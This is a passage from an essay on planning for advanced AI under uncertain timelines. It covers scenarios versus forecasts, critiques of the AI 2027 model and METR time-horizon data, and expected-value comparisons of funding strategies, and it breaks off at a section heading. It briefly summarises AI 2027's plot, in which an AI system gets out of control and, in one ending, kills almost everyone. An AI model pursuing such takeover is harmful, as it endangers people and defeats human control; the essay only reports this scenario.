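# Planning for one AI future when many are plausible

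## Scenarios, forecasts and what it means to act on one

Governments, companies, research funders and individuals who prepare for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to make decisions before they know how the technology will develop. In some accounts, AI systems overtake human experts in almost every field within a few years. In others, progress slows, or the systems improve quickly but businesses and public services take decades to adopt them. Different futures call for different actions. A foundation that expects very capable AI within three years will probably spend its money now on people who already work in the field, while one that expects it in thirty years may do better to fund doctoral students.

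A common response is to pick one account of the future, often the most vivid or most discussed, and do whatever would be best if it came true. Military analysts, oil companies and central banks faced the question of whether this is a reasonable way to plan before it came up for AI, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

A scenario describes one way the future could go, whether or not its writers think it likely. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published *AI 2040*, a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. It is described as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Other scenarios come in sets. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers British policymakers several futures to plan with, on the grounds that the course of AI remains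 highly uncertain. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, describes a more mechanical way to build a set, which is to choose a few features of the world that matter for the decision, give each a few possible values, and treat every combination as a scenario. For example, three dates for the arrival of human-level AI and three levels of difficulty in making it safe give nine scenarios.

The people who developed scenario planning wanted planners to rely less on one expected future. In the late 1940s, Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, began telling short stories about the many ways hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, according to strategy+business. Millett (2014) writes in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* that Kahn presented these stories as hypothetical and gave them no probabilities. Pierre Wack, who adapted the method for the oil company Royal Dutch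 Shell in the early 1970s, wrote in *Scenarios* (1985) that "no single 'right' projection can be deduced from past behavior". Wack and his colleague Edward Newland asked only that a scenario be plausible, according to Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers in the Harvard Business Review (2013).

### Forecasts and their centres

A forecast is a claim about how likely an event, a date or a quantity is. A full forecast of a date is a probability distribution, which gives each possible date a probability so that the probabilities add up to 100 percent. A central forecast reduces the distribution to a single best estimate, usually its mean or median.

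These summaries can differ widely. The table below gives an invented AI timeline (an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability).

| Year of arrival | Probability | Probability of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 15% | 60% |
| 2032 | 15% | 75% |
| 2035 | 15% | 90% |
| 2050 | 10% | 100% |

The mode, the single most probable year, is 2028. The median, the year by which the probability of arrival reaches one half, is 2030. The mean, the sum of each year multiplied by its probability, is 2032.3. The three differ because the distribution is skewed, since arrival cannot come much before 2028 but can come long after. Moving the last row from 2050 to 2070 raises the mean by two years and leaves the mode and the median unchanged. If the last row read "never", the distribution would have no mean, but its median would still be 2030. Three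 people with identical beliefs could therefore name 2028, 2030 and 2032 as their year, and the one who named 2028 would have a 70 percent chance of being wrong.

Newspapers have made this mistake with real timelines. When the AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, 2027 was the modal year. Two of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, had medians of 2028 and 2031 for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches top human experts at nearly all mental work. Several newspapers later compared that mode with newer medians, which made the authors' change of mind look larger than it was, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid 2028, according to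 the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

A single median year hides how widely a forecast is spread. One remedy is to report two points of the distribution, as AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes for a survey of AI experts. The experts' pooled answers gave a 20 percent chance that full automation of work would be feasible by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103, a gap of 55 years. The survey predates much of the recent progress in AI, so these years are dated.

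Even specialists can easily confuse scenarios with forecasts. In April 2026 the Bank of England published three scenarios for the British economy, A, B and C, and, very unusually, no central forecast. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the committee that sets interest rates, explains that none of them was the Bank's best guess. Bank staff had placed the energy prices in scenario C at about the 95th percentile, meaning they saw roughly a 5 percent chance of anything worse. Taylor passes on a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, that people shown an odd number of scenarios tend to assume the middle one is the forecast.

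### Illustrating, testing and fixing a plan

People use scenarios for at least three purposes, and objections that are fair to one of them often miss the others.

A scenario can illustrate a possibility with a concrete story, which lets people discuss a future they would otherwise dismiss, even if most of the story's details never happen. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland accepted the interviewer's suggestion that the story's broad shape was reasonable even though many of its specifics were unlikely, since any actual future will also contain many unlikely specifics. Showing that a detail is improbable is therefore a weak objection to a scenario used as an illustration.

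A scenario can also test a plan. A fire drill shows whether people can get out of a building, even though nobody running it expects a fire that afternoon. The Federal Reserve (2026) tests large American banks in a similar way. In its 2026 test, 32 banks face an imaginary recession in which unemployment climbs to 10 percent, house prices drop by about 30 percent and commercial property loses 39 percent of its value. The Federal Reserve states that the scenarios are not forecasts. It wants to know whether the banks could keep lending through such a recession, so the recession only has to be severe and conceivable.

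Finally, a planner can act on a scenario, which means choosing the action that would be best if it came true and giving the other scenarios no weight. Only this use is in dispute. For example, a bank would be acting on a scenario if it passed the Federal Reserve's test and then sold all its property loans because the test's imaginary recession would make them worthless.

A plan's dependence on one scenario is often hard to see. In *Lessons from RAND's Work on Planning Under Uncertainty for National Security* (2012), Paul Davis describes a routine that many analysts regard as good practice, in which they show the policymaker the key assumptions, get agreement, and then present the results. Davis considers this inadequate even when the policymaker finds the assumptions reasonable. The plan still depends on them, and agreeing to them doesn't prepare anyone for their failure. Planning on a central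 forecast can lead to the same problem, but the planner at least has a distribution behind the number and, in a field with a long record, past errors to check it against.

### Deep uncertainty

How a planner should treat the other scenarios depends on the kind of uncertainty involved. Davis calls uncertainty normal when people understand the phenomenon and know how to value the outcomes, as with the odds in poker. Under deep uncertainty, they lack confident knowledge of at least one of three things: the model that describes the phenomenon, the relevant probability distributions, or the value of the outcomes.

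Robert Lempert, also of RAND, includes disagreement in his definition. In *Decision Support for Wicked Problems* (Lempert 2021), uncertainty is deep when the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how likely the alternative futures are or how actions lead to consequences. By this definition, two confident experts who disagree with each other can leave a government deeply uncertain. In RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, which now combines the two definitions, uncertainty is deep when experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on the models, the probabilities or the values.

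Advanced AI can raise all of these difficulties at once. People disagree about which model of AI progress is right, for instance whether AI that does AI research would speed progress up sharply or soon run short of computing power. They give different probabilities that advanced AI will arrive by a given date. They also disagree about whether a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe is worth a long delay in new medicines.

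The case against acting on one scenario holds even when uncertainty is not deep. Someone who knew that the probabilities in the table above were exactly right would still have to ask what happens to a plan made for 2028 if the year turns out to be 2035. There is a standard way to answer that question when the probabilities are known, but under deep uncertainty the choice of method is itself open to argument.

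### The argument in four premises

The case against acting on a single scenario runs as follows.

1. Several scenarios are plausible, and they call for different actions.
2. Neither the evidence nor the planner's aims single out the scenario that the planner has chosen.
3. The action that is best in the chosen scenario may do badly in the others.
4. There are usable ways to choose an action that take the other scenarios into account.

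Therefore the chosen scenario gives weak guidance: the advice would change if the planner had picked another scenario with equally good support.

The conclusion is only about how strongly a scenario supports acting on it. The scenario may still come true, and the recommended action may be right on other grounds. A foundation that spends everything now because it has read a convincing story about the next three years may be doing the right thing, but the story alone gives it little reason to think so if an equally well supported story has AI arriving in thirty years. However, a planner who acts on one scenario may be assuming that one of the premises is false, and any of them could be.

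Premise 1 fails if only one scenario is plausible, or if several are plausible but the best action is the same in all of them. For example, if an AI company ought to protect its systems from theft whether powerful AI is three years away or twenty, it can reach that decision using either scenario. Davis reports that even modest exploration tends to show that many uncertain factors matter little to the choice at hand. The premise therefore needs checking for each decision, since it may hold for the foundation's grants but fail for the company's security.

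Evidence can defeat premise 2. In 1972 Wack's team at Shell wrote a scenario in which oil supply kept pace with demand, and found that it required three very unlikely things together: large discoveries in every oil region, producing countries willing to deplete their reserves for consumers' benefit, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity. Wack writes that by 1973 the team regarded a supply disruption as certain and was unsure only about its timing, its size and the reactions to it. If they read the evidence correctly, preparing for a disruption was not an arbitrary choice. The embargo that autumn supports their reading, but this is the head planner's own account, written twelve years later. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history of the Shell scenarios, argues that the company also used them strategically, to answer arguments about oil from the exporting countries and the Club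 of Rome.

A planner's aims can also justify singling out one scenario, even when the evidence doesn't favor it. A fire brigade prepares for fires because that is its job. A funder may concentrate on an unlikely scenario because its money would do far more good there than elsewhere, which is known as leverage. A slight edge in probability is a harder case. In the table, 2028 is twice as likely as any other single year, but its probability is still below half. Whether such an edge is enough to single it out depends on how bad a mistake would be.

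Premise 3 concerns that loss. It is false when the action that is best in the chosen scenario does nearly as well in the others, or when the planner can undo it with little loss. Shell's planners wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to estimate the company's regret if it prepared too early. Regret is the gap, within one scenario, between the result of the chosen action and the best result available there. A planner who looks only at the chosen scenario cannot see the regret in the others. Davis describes two strategies that look the same in the standard case because both are likely to succeed there, although one also has a chance of success across a much wider range of conditions.

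Premise 4 would be false if every way of taking the other scenarios into account took more resources than it saved, or were as arbitrary as picking one. The worry has some basis. Convergence Analysis counts 486 combinations in a study of European competition law and AI by Hua and Belfield, and more than 15 million in a study of AI risk by Kilian and colleagues. Nobody can think through that many futures by hand, and anyone who shortens the list has to decide what to leave out. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can supply with confidence the probabilities needed to weigh the scenarios. But several of the approaches Davis lists are ordinary, such as postponing the decision until more is known, paying for information, or buying a hedge, which gives up some gain in one scenario to limit the loss in another. The premise requires only that one such approach be usable for the decision at hand. A planner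 who cannot wait, learn more or hedge, and who has no defensible way to weigh or compare the scenarios, might have nothing better to do than pick one and act on it.

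## Why the choice of one AI scenario is often arbitrary

The argument against acting on a single scenario starts from two testable claims. The first is that several scenarios are plausible and call for different actions. The second is that nothing favors the planner's chosen scenario over the others.

Different scenarios for advanced AI call for different actions. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan, sell, write, publish and read it. A book begun in 2026 would therefore come too late if AI transforms the world in 2028, but it may matter a great deal if that happens in 2035. Plans tailored to today's American government, leading AI companies and supply of chips may be useless by 2035, because much can change in nine years, as shown by the absence of large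 language models nine years before Ord wrote.

It is harder to tell whether the evidence favours one date enough to plan on it alone. *AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario, is a good test case because its authors published the forecasting model behind it, and critics have examined both the scenario and the model.

### How AI 2027 got its year

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a month-by-month story of the near future. They wrote the first period, up to the middle of 2025, then worked out what would follow, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and repeated the process. They drew on trends, war games, expert feedback and experience of working at OpenAI.

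AI 2027 describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds a series of AI agents, each of which helps develop the next. China steals one of them early in 2027. By March, AI does the company's coding, and in the autumn a newspaper reports that its newest system is out of control. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race with China continues and AI kills almost everyone, while in the other the company slows down and people keep control. The race ending came first, and the second was added to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. A planner who accepted every event up to that autumn would still not know which ending to prepare for.

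The year in the title of *AI 2027* depends partly on when its authors began writing. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace 99 percent of remote jobs was once 2027, and the scenario took its name from that. By publication, the authors still thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians were later. In the discussion *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, one of them explains that by then it was too late to delay the whole story by a year. If they had started a little later, they might well have published "AI 2028" instead.

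A scenario written one step at a time also tends to reach its ending too early. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a personal essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, attributes this to the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect projects to run more smoothly than they do. A war, a harsh new law or a scandal at a leading company is unlikely in any given month, so a writer who always picks the most plausible next step leaves all of them out. Some will happen anyway, and such setbacks can slow AI down more than lucky breaks can speed it up.

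### Six curves through the same data

Much of the evidence for early dates comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete with a given reliability. METR expects a model with an 80 percent horizon of one hour to succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take a human expert an hour. In early 2025, the best models had 80 percent horizons of about 15 minutes.

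To predict when AI will become a superhuman coder, a forecaster needs a threshold and a curve. The threshold is the horizon at which an AI can do all the coding work of the best engineer at a leading AI company, much faster and more cheaply. Two of the forecasters behind the AI 2027 model disagreed about it by a factor of 80. Nikola Jurkovic put it at a month and a half, and Eli Lifland put it at ten years.

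The curve extends the past growth of horizons into the future. A computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked through the code in June 2025 and objected most strongly to this part. The model gave about 40 percent weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, the next about 3.65. These times form a geometric series, so that *n* doublings take

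4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, and infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite around the start of 2029, whatever its starting value. As titotal points out, the curve would still reach superhuman coding before the end of 2029 if the starting horizon were one nanosecond and the threshold were a trillion years. But the date is sensitive to how quickly the doubling time shrinks. If it shrank by 8 percent with each doubling instead of 10, the limit would rise from 45 months to 56. The original model included no uncertainty about that rate.

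The past data are not enough to determine which curve is right. METR had only 11 data points at the time, and titotal fitted two different curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters. Both curves fit the data almost equally well, but by 2030 one gives an infinite time horizon and the other gives a horizon of a few months.

The critique ends with six curves, each with a plausible-sounding reason behind it. The table shows when each one reaches Jurkovic's threshold and Lifland's.

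| Curve | Assumption | 1.5-month horizon | 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last; the earliest models don't count | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 model | Each doubling takes 10% less time, and AI also speeds up AI research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| New normal | Steady doubling at the faster pace of 2024–2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
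| Quadexp | Growth has been speeding up gently all along and continues to | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR trend | Steady doubling at the long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Fast growth for a year or two, then a ceiling | Never | Never |

These curves are not equally well supported, and titotal endorsed none of them. The hyperexponential and new normal curves are justified only if there is a reason to ignore older models, and the AI 2027 curve fits the record poorly. But a planner who kept only the two curves that follow the whole record, quadexp and the METR trend, would still have dates from 2029 to 2035.

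Lifland replied within hours for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. In the AI Futures Project's longer *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they agree that many different lines fit the data and say they would gladly have published that part of the critique on their own blog. After they corrected the problems that titotal and another critic found, the median date for superhuman coders under Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of their arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

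They disagree with titotal about what to do when the data fit more than one curve, and think argument can help choose between them. They argue that an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by METR's definition, and that a curve that reaches infinity at a finite level of computing power must at some point rise faster than it would by steady doubling. They also argue that very long tasks all draw on similar skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than going from one minute to two. They respond to the nanosecond example by saying that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time.

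These are good reasons to give faster-than-exponential curves some weight, but they provide little evidence about when the bend begins. Lifland estimated that each doubling of task length gets about 7 percent easier between tasks of hours and tasks of weeks, and about 30 percent easier between weeks and years. The arguments favour a range of curves that reach superhuman coding in different years.

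Lifland argues more convincingly that nobody can avoid the question of when AI will arrive. Law school costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career, so it makes less sense if AI will soon do a lawyer's work. A student who enrols while refusing to think about speculative technology has in effect assumed that AI is far off, while avoiding all costly commitments means assuming that it may be near. A poor model of early arrival therefore doesn't justify planning for late arrival. Titotal recommends plans that can survive extreme uncertainty.

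### What later measurements have ruled out

Eighteen months of new evidence have narrowed the range at both ends. The fastest curves fell behind early. In August 2025, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that OpenAI's GPT-5 had an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter on the post noted that the curve on AI 2027's published graph reached four hours by the end of that year. Lifland had already conceded to titotal that this curve was a rough illustration and did not come from the model, but the model's own fastest dates also look too early. In August 2026, after the mid-2026 date had passed, the AI Futures Project still expected even a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder to be about a year or more away. The AI 2027 curve's other date, the end of 2026, would require a horizon of ten years. In September METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of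 Anthropic's strongest models and then unreleased, could fully automate AI research and development, which makes a ten-year horizon hard to believe.

The METR trend of a doubling every seven months, or roughly a threefold rise each year, has turned out too slow. According to *METR Time Horizons*, which analyses METR's revised measurements of early 2026, horizons now grow about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, so a seven-month doubling would have produced about five hours by April 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks in between, but the gap is large.

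So far there is no sign of the last-gasp curve's ceiling either. A ceiling is still possible, since titotal chose the height of ten hours arbitrarily and growth could stop at a higher level. The curves that remain plausible run roughly from new normal to quadexp, or 2027 to 2031, and a later plateau is also possible.

The measurements have also become harder to interpret. When METR (2026) updated its tests in January, it had relatively few tasks left that the newest models could not do. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

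Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always require the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth in time horizons may come from models passing through the range where longer tasks are barely harder. The AI Futures Project has turned to other measures, partly because it is unclear which time horizon, if any, would correspond to fully automated coding.

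### Forecasts at the end of 2026

A forecaster can name a most likely year for advanced AI and still be very uncertain about when it will arrive. Ord's essay for Forethought describes the forecast of Kokotajlo, one of the best-known people who expect advanced AI soon, as it stood in March 2026. The forecast was for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 percent chance that such AI would exist by then. The median was 2030, and the 80 percent interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the distribution, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

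By November, one group's forecasts had moved a long way. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given the superhuman AI researcher only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The group's latest estimates of the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent.

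Most of the change came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From inside the company, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone had sped progress up 1.7 times. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4 percent.

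This is the strongest evidence yet for an early date, and a planner who ignored it would be mistaken. It may even be enough to reject the second premise for some decisions, such as whether to have an emergency plan ready for 2027. But it does not justify planning on 2027 alone. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues got dates for the superhuman AI researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reaches a forecast of superintelligence within a year by naive extrapolation, but only if the acceleration compounds. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent,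 and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, though Lifland and colleagues urge companies and governments to do so.

Comparisons of real events with the original story, AI 2027, have shifted in the same way. In August the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at about 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace, and found no sign that China had nationalised its AI projects, which happens in the story in mid-2026. In November the group concluded that reality was ahead of the story on a different measure, with AI already speeding up research by an amount the story reaches only five months later.

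Older forecasts from larger groups mostly give later dates and wider ranges. According to the MIRI essay, the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold both had a median of 2031 for artificial general intelligence in spring 2025, with the most likely date around the end of 2027. Ord reports that the average wait forecast on Metaculus had fallen from about 50 years to about five within five years. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 about when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers' expected wait fell by about 30 percent between the two surveys, but the 80 percent intervals for their pooled answers still ran from years to centuries. In March 2026, Ord's own median was 2038 for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the pace of science.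 These forecasts concern different milestones, and all of them predate METR's assessment. They deserve less weight now, but one heavily redacted report is not enough reason to disregard them.

### "Most likely" depends on how the future is divided

If a planner accepts that nobody knows the date and decides to prepare for the most likely scenario, even a complete probability distribution won't give a single answer to which scenario that is. Ord's essay shows Kokotajlo's March 2026 distribution divided by American presidential term, as follows:

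| When the AI arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| Current term, until January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, until January 2033 | 35% |
| The term after that, until January 2037 | 13% |
| Any later term | 24% |

The next term is the most likely period, at 35 percent. But merging the last two rows into "after January 2033" makes that period the most likely, at 37 percent. Splitting the forecast into single years instead makes 2028 the most likely, and 2028 falls in the current term. A planner who wants to prepare for the most likely scenario can therefore arrive at three different periods using one person's beliefs on one day.

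Dividing time more finely does not solve the problem, because the same forecast can peak at different times depending on the scale used to plot it. Suppose the wait for advanced AI has a median of ten years and follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its natural logarithm follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1. Plotted against years, the curve peaks at 10 × e⁻¹, or about 3.7 years. Plotted against the logarithm of the wait, where going from 5 to 10 years takes up as much room as going from 10 to 20, it peaks at ten years.

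Scenarios described in words have the same weakness, and it is harder to notice because nobody states how much each one covers. "AI progress slows down" is true of many possible histories, while AI 2027 describes a single history in detail. A planner may find the first more likely than the second only because someone defined it more broadly.

Planners can sensibly divide the future into scenarios based on the decision they face. For Ord's book, the question is whether transformative AI arrives before the book can have an effect. He puts the chance of that within five years at about one in five, so the book is about four times as likely to be in time as too late. This division doesn't depend on presidential terms. A two-year research grant and a thirty-year mortgage each need a different dividing line, so the most likely scenario depends on the decision.

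### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening given that the earlier ones did. The whole scenario then has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, even though a reader who checks the steps one at a time will find each likely.

A story with no surprises can still be more likely than any other single story. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of going as expected, regardless of the others. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, the one with no surprises has a probability of 11 percent, and any particular sequence with one surprise has less than 3 percent. But many sequences contain surprises, so the chance of exactly two surprises is 30 percent, almost three times the chance of none. This is why the MIRI essay can call AI 2027 unrealistically smooth and still rate it above every rival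 story. If most surprises cause delays, it also explains why the most likely story ends earlier than the median forecast.

The 11 percent is the probability of the whole story, not of its ending alone. AI could become superhuman without OpenBrain or Chinese spies, so a critic who multiplies the probabilities of the story's steps will underestimate the probability of its ending.

People often judge a detailed story to be more probable than a plain one, even when the detailed story includes everything in the plain one and so can't be more probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who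 is active in the feminist movement. 85 percent chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

Some of the students may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their answer reasonable. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments avoids this problem and is closer to scenario planning. In 1982 they questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. Nobody compared the two questions. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent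 for both events.

It isn't obvious which group made the mistake. The invasion gave forecasters a cause that the first group may not have considered, so the first group's estimate may have been too low. Detailed scenarios can help planners notice causes they would otherwise miss. But the two averages cannot both be right, and the same distortion can affect anyone who compares a detailed scenario with a bare one.

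Asking for counts instead of percentages can greatly reduce the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure was higher in 65 percent of the answers. When they asked how many out of 100 men instead, that share fell to 25 percent. Someone who finds AI 2027 convincing could likewise ask in how many of 100 possible futures China steals the model, the coders are superhuman by March and the newspaper gets the story in October.

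Picturing an event can also make it seem more likely. In *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (1982), Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to think the event was more likely to happen to them. In a further experiment, they told some homeowners about the benefits of cable television and asked others to imagine enjoying them. About 20 percent of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47 percent of the second. This last result is about behavior rather than belief, but both matter to anyone worried that planners will act on a vivid story.

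Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, but the effect can reverse when the event is hard to picture. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Those who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it than students who had only read about the symptoms. Those who imagined vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it. If AI scenarios work the same way, a rogue system in a company's data centre will seem more likely than thirty years of slow change in offices and hospitals, which is just as possible but much harder to imagine.

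### The mayor and the volcano

When the evidence is consistent with many timelines, it is a mistake to prepare for only one of them. Ord expects many government ministers to feel free to choose the timeline they prefer, because the evidence does not disprove it, when an expert explains how uncertain the timelines are.

He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year. The experts also consider it credible that the volcano won't erupt, so the mayor carries on as if it won't. Picking 2027 or 2035 can be arbitrary, but the mayor's choice isn't, because a quiet year is four times as likely as an eruption. The mayor's mistake is to ignore what would happen to the town if the volcano did erupt.

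## What is lost by doing what is best in one scenario

Judging how serious the mayor's mistake is requires comparing the damage from an eruption with the cost of precautions. Someone planning for AI likewise has to compare what each action would achieve in every scenario, including the less likely ones. This comparison tests the argument's third premise, that the best action in the chosen scenario may do badly in the others, and measures the loss.

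Let U(d, s) be the value of taking action d if scenario s comes true, in whatever unit the planner cares about, and let p(s) be the probability of that scenario. The expected value of an action is its value in each scenario multiplied by the scenario's probability, summed over all the scenarios:

EV(d) = Σ p(s) × U(d, s)

A planner who acts on scenario s takes the action for which U(d, s) is highest. Call this action bₛ. A planner who weighs all the scenarios takes the action for which EV(d) is highest. Call this one w. The cost of planning on one scenario is the difference between their expected values:

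Cost(s) = EV(w) − EV(bₛ)

The loss is never negative, since no action has a higher expected value than w. It is zero if both planners choose the same action.

### Four ways to spend a budget

Suppose a foundation preparing for transformative AI considers three scenarios, in which the AI arrives early (before January 2029), in a middle period (between January 2029 and January 2033) or late. Kokotajlo's forecast of March 2026 gives these scenarios probabilities of 28, 35 and 37 percent. The foundation can put its whole budget into emergency measures, new institutions or the long-term training of specialists, or divide the money among them. The payoffs in the table are invented, and 100 is the most the budget could achieve in each scenario.

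| Action | Early (28%) | Middle (35%) | Late (37%) | Expected value | Loss compared with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures | 100 | 30 | 0 | 38.5 | 28.25 |
| New institutions | 10 | 100 | 40 | 52.6 | 14.15 |
| Long-term training | 0 | 30 | 100 | 47.5 | 19.25 |
| Mixture | 65 | 70 | 65 | 66.75 | 0 |

The expected value of emergency measures, for example, is 0.28 × 100 + 0.35 × 30 + 0.37 × 0 = 38.5. A foundation that acts on the early scenario therefore gives up 28.25 points, more than two fifths of the mixture's expected value.

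The mixture has the highest expected value but is best in no scenario, so nobody who plans on a single scenario would choose it. Even a foundation that considers all three scenarios can miss it if it only looks for the best action in each, because the mixture isn't one of those three actions. In *Models and model value in stochastic programming*, John Birge warns that planners who find the best decision for each scenario still have to choose among those decisions, and that their choice may be far from the best available.

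The late scenario is the most likely, but planning for it is worth less than planning for the middle one. New institutions, the plan for the middle scenario, still achieve 40 points if AI arrives late, while specialist training, the plan for the late scenario, achieves only 30 if AI arrives in the middle period. So even a foundation that had to act on one scenario shouldn't automatically pick the most likely.

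In his essay for Forethought, Ord writes that planners who act as if AI will arrive in the most likely presidential term lose their hedge against an early arrival and the chance to benefit from a late one. In the table, a foundation that puts everything into new institutions falls 55 points behind the mixture if AI comes early and 25 points behind if it comes late.

The foundation would have to be about 60 percent sure of an early arrival before emergency measures alone became its best choice. They beat the mixture by 35 points in the early scenario, but fall behind by 40 in the middle one and 65 in the late one. If the two later scenarios keep their relative probabilities, the average shortfall across them is about 53 points, and 35p exceeds 53(1 − p) once p, the probability of an early arrival, passes about 0.6. The same calculation gives thresholds of about 56 percent for new institutions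 and 59 percent for training. Kokotajlo's March forecast makes one scenario only slightly more likely than the others, which is far below these thresholds. But the AI Futures Project's highest estimate in November, 65 percent before 2028, would be enough with these payoffs.

The result also depends on the mixture's payoffs, which are based on the assumption that the first part of the money spent on each effort does most of the good. If those payoffs were lower, new institutions could be the better choice.

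If the foundation knew which scenario would come true, it could always get 100 points. The mixture falls 33.25 points short of that, and only better information could recover the difference. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, define information value as the expected gain from learning an uncertain fact and changing the decision accordingly. A foundation that acts on the early scenario falls 61.5 points short, and it could have avoided 28.25 points of that loss by choosing the mixture, without learning anything new.

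### A farmer who doesn't know the weather

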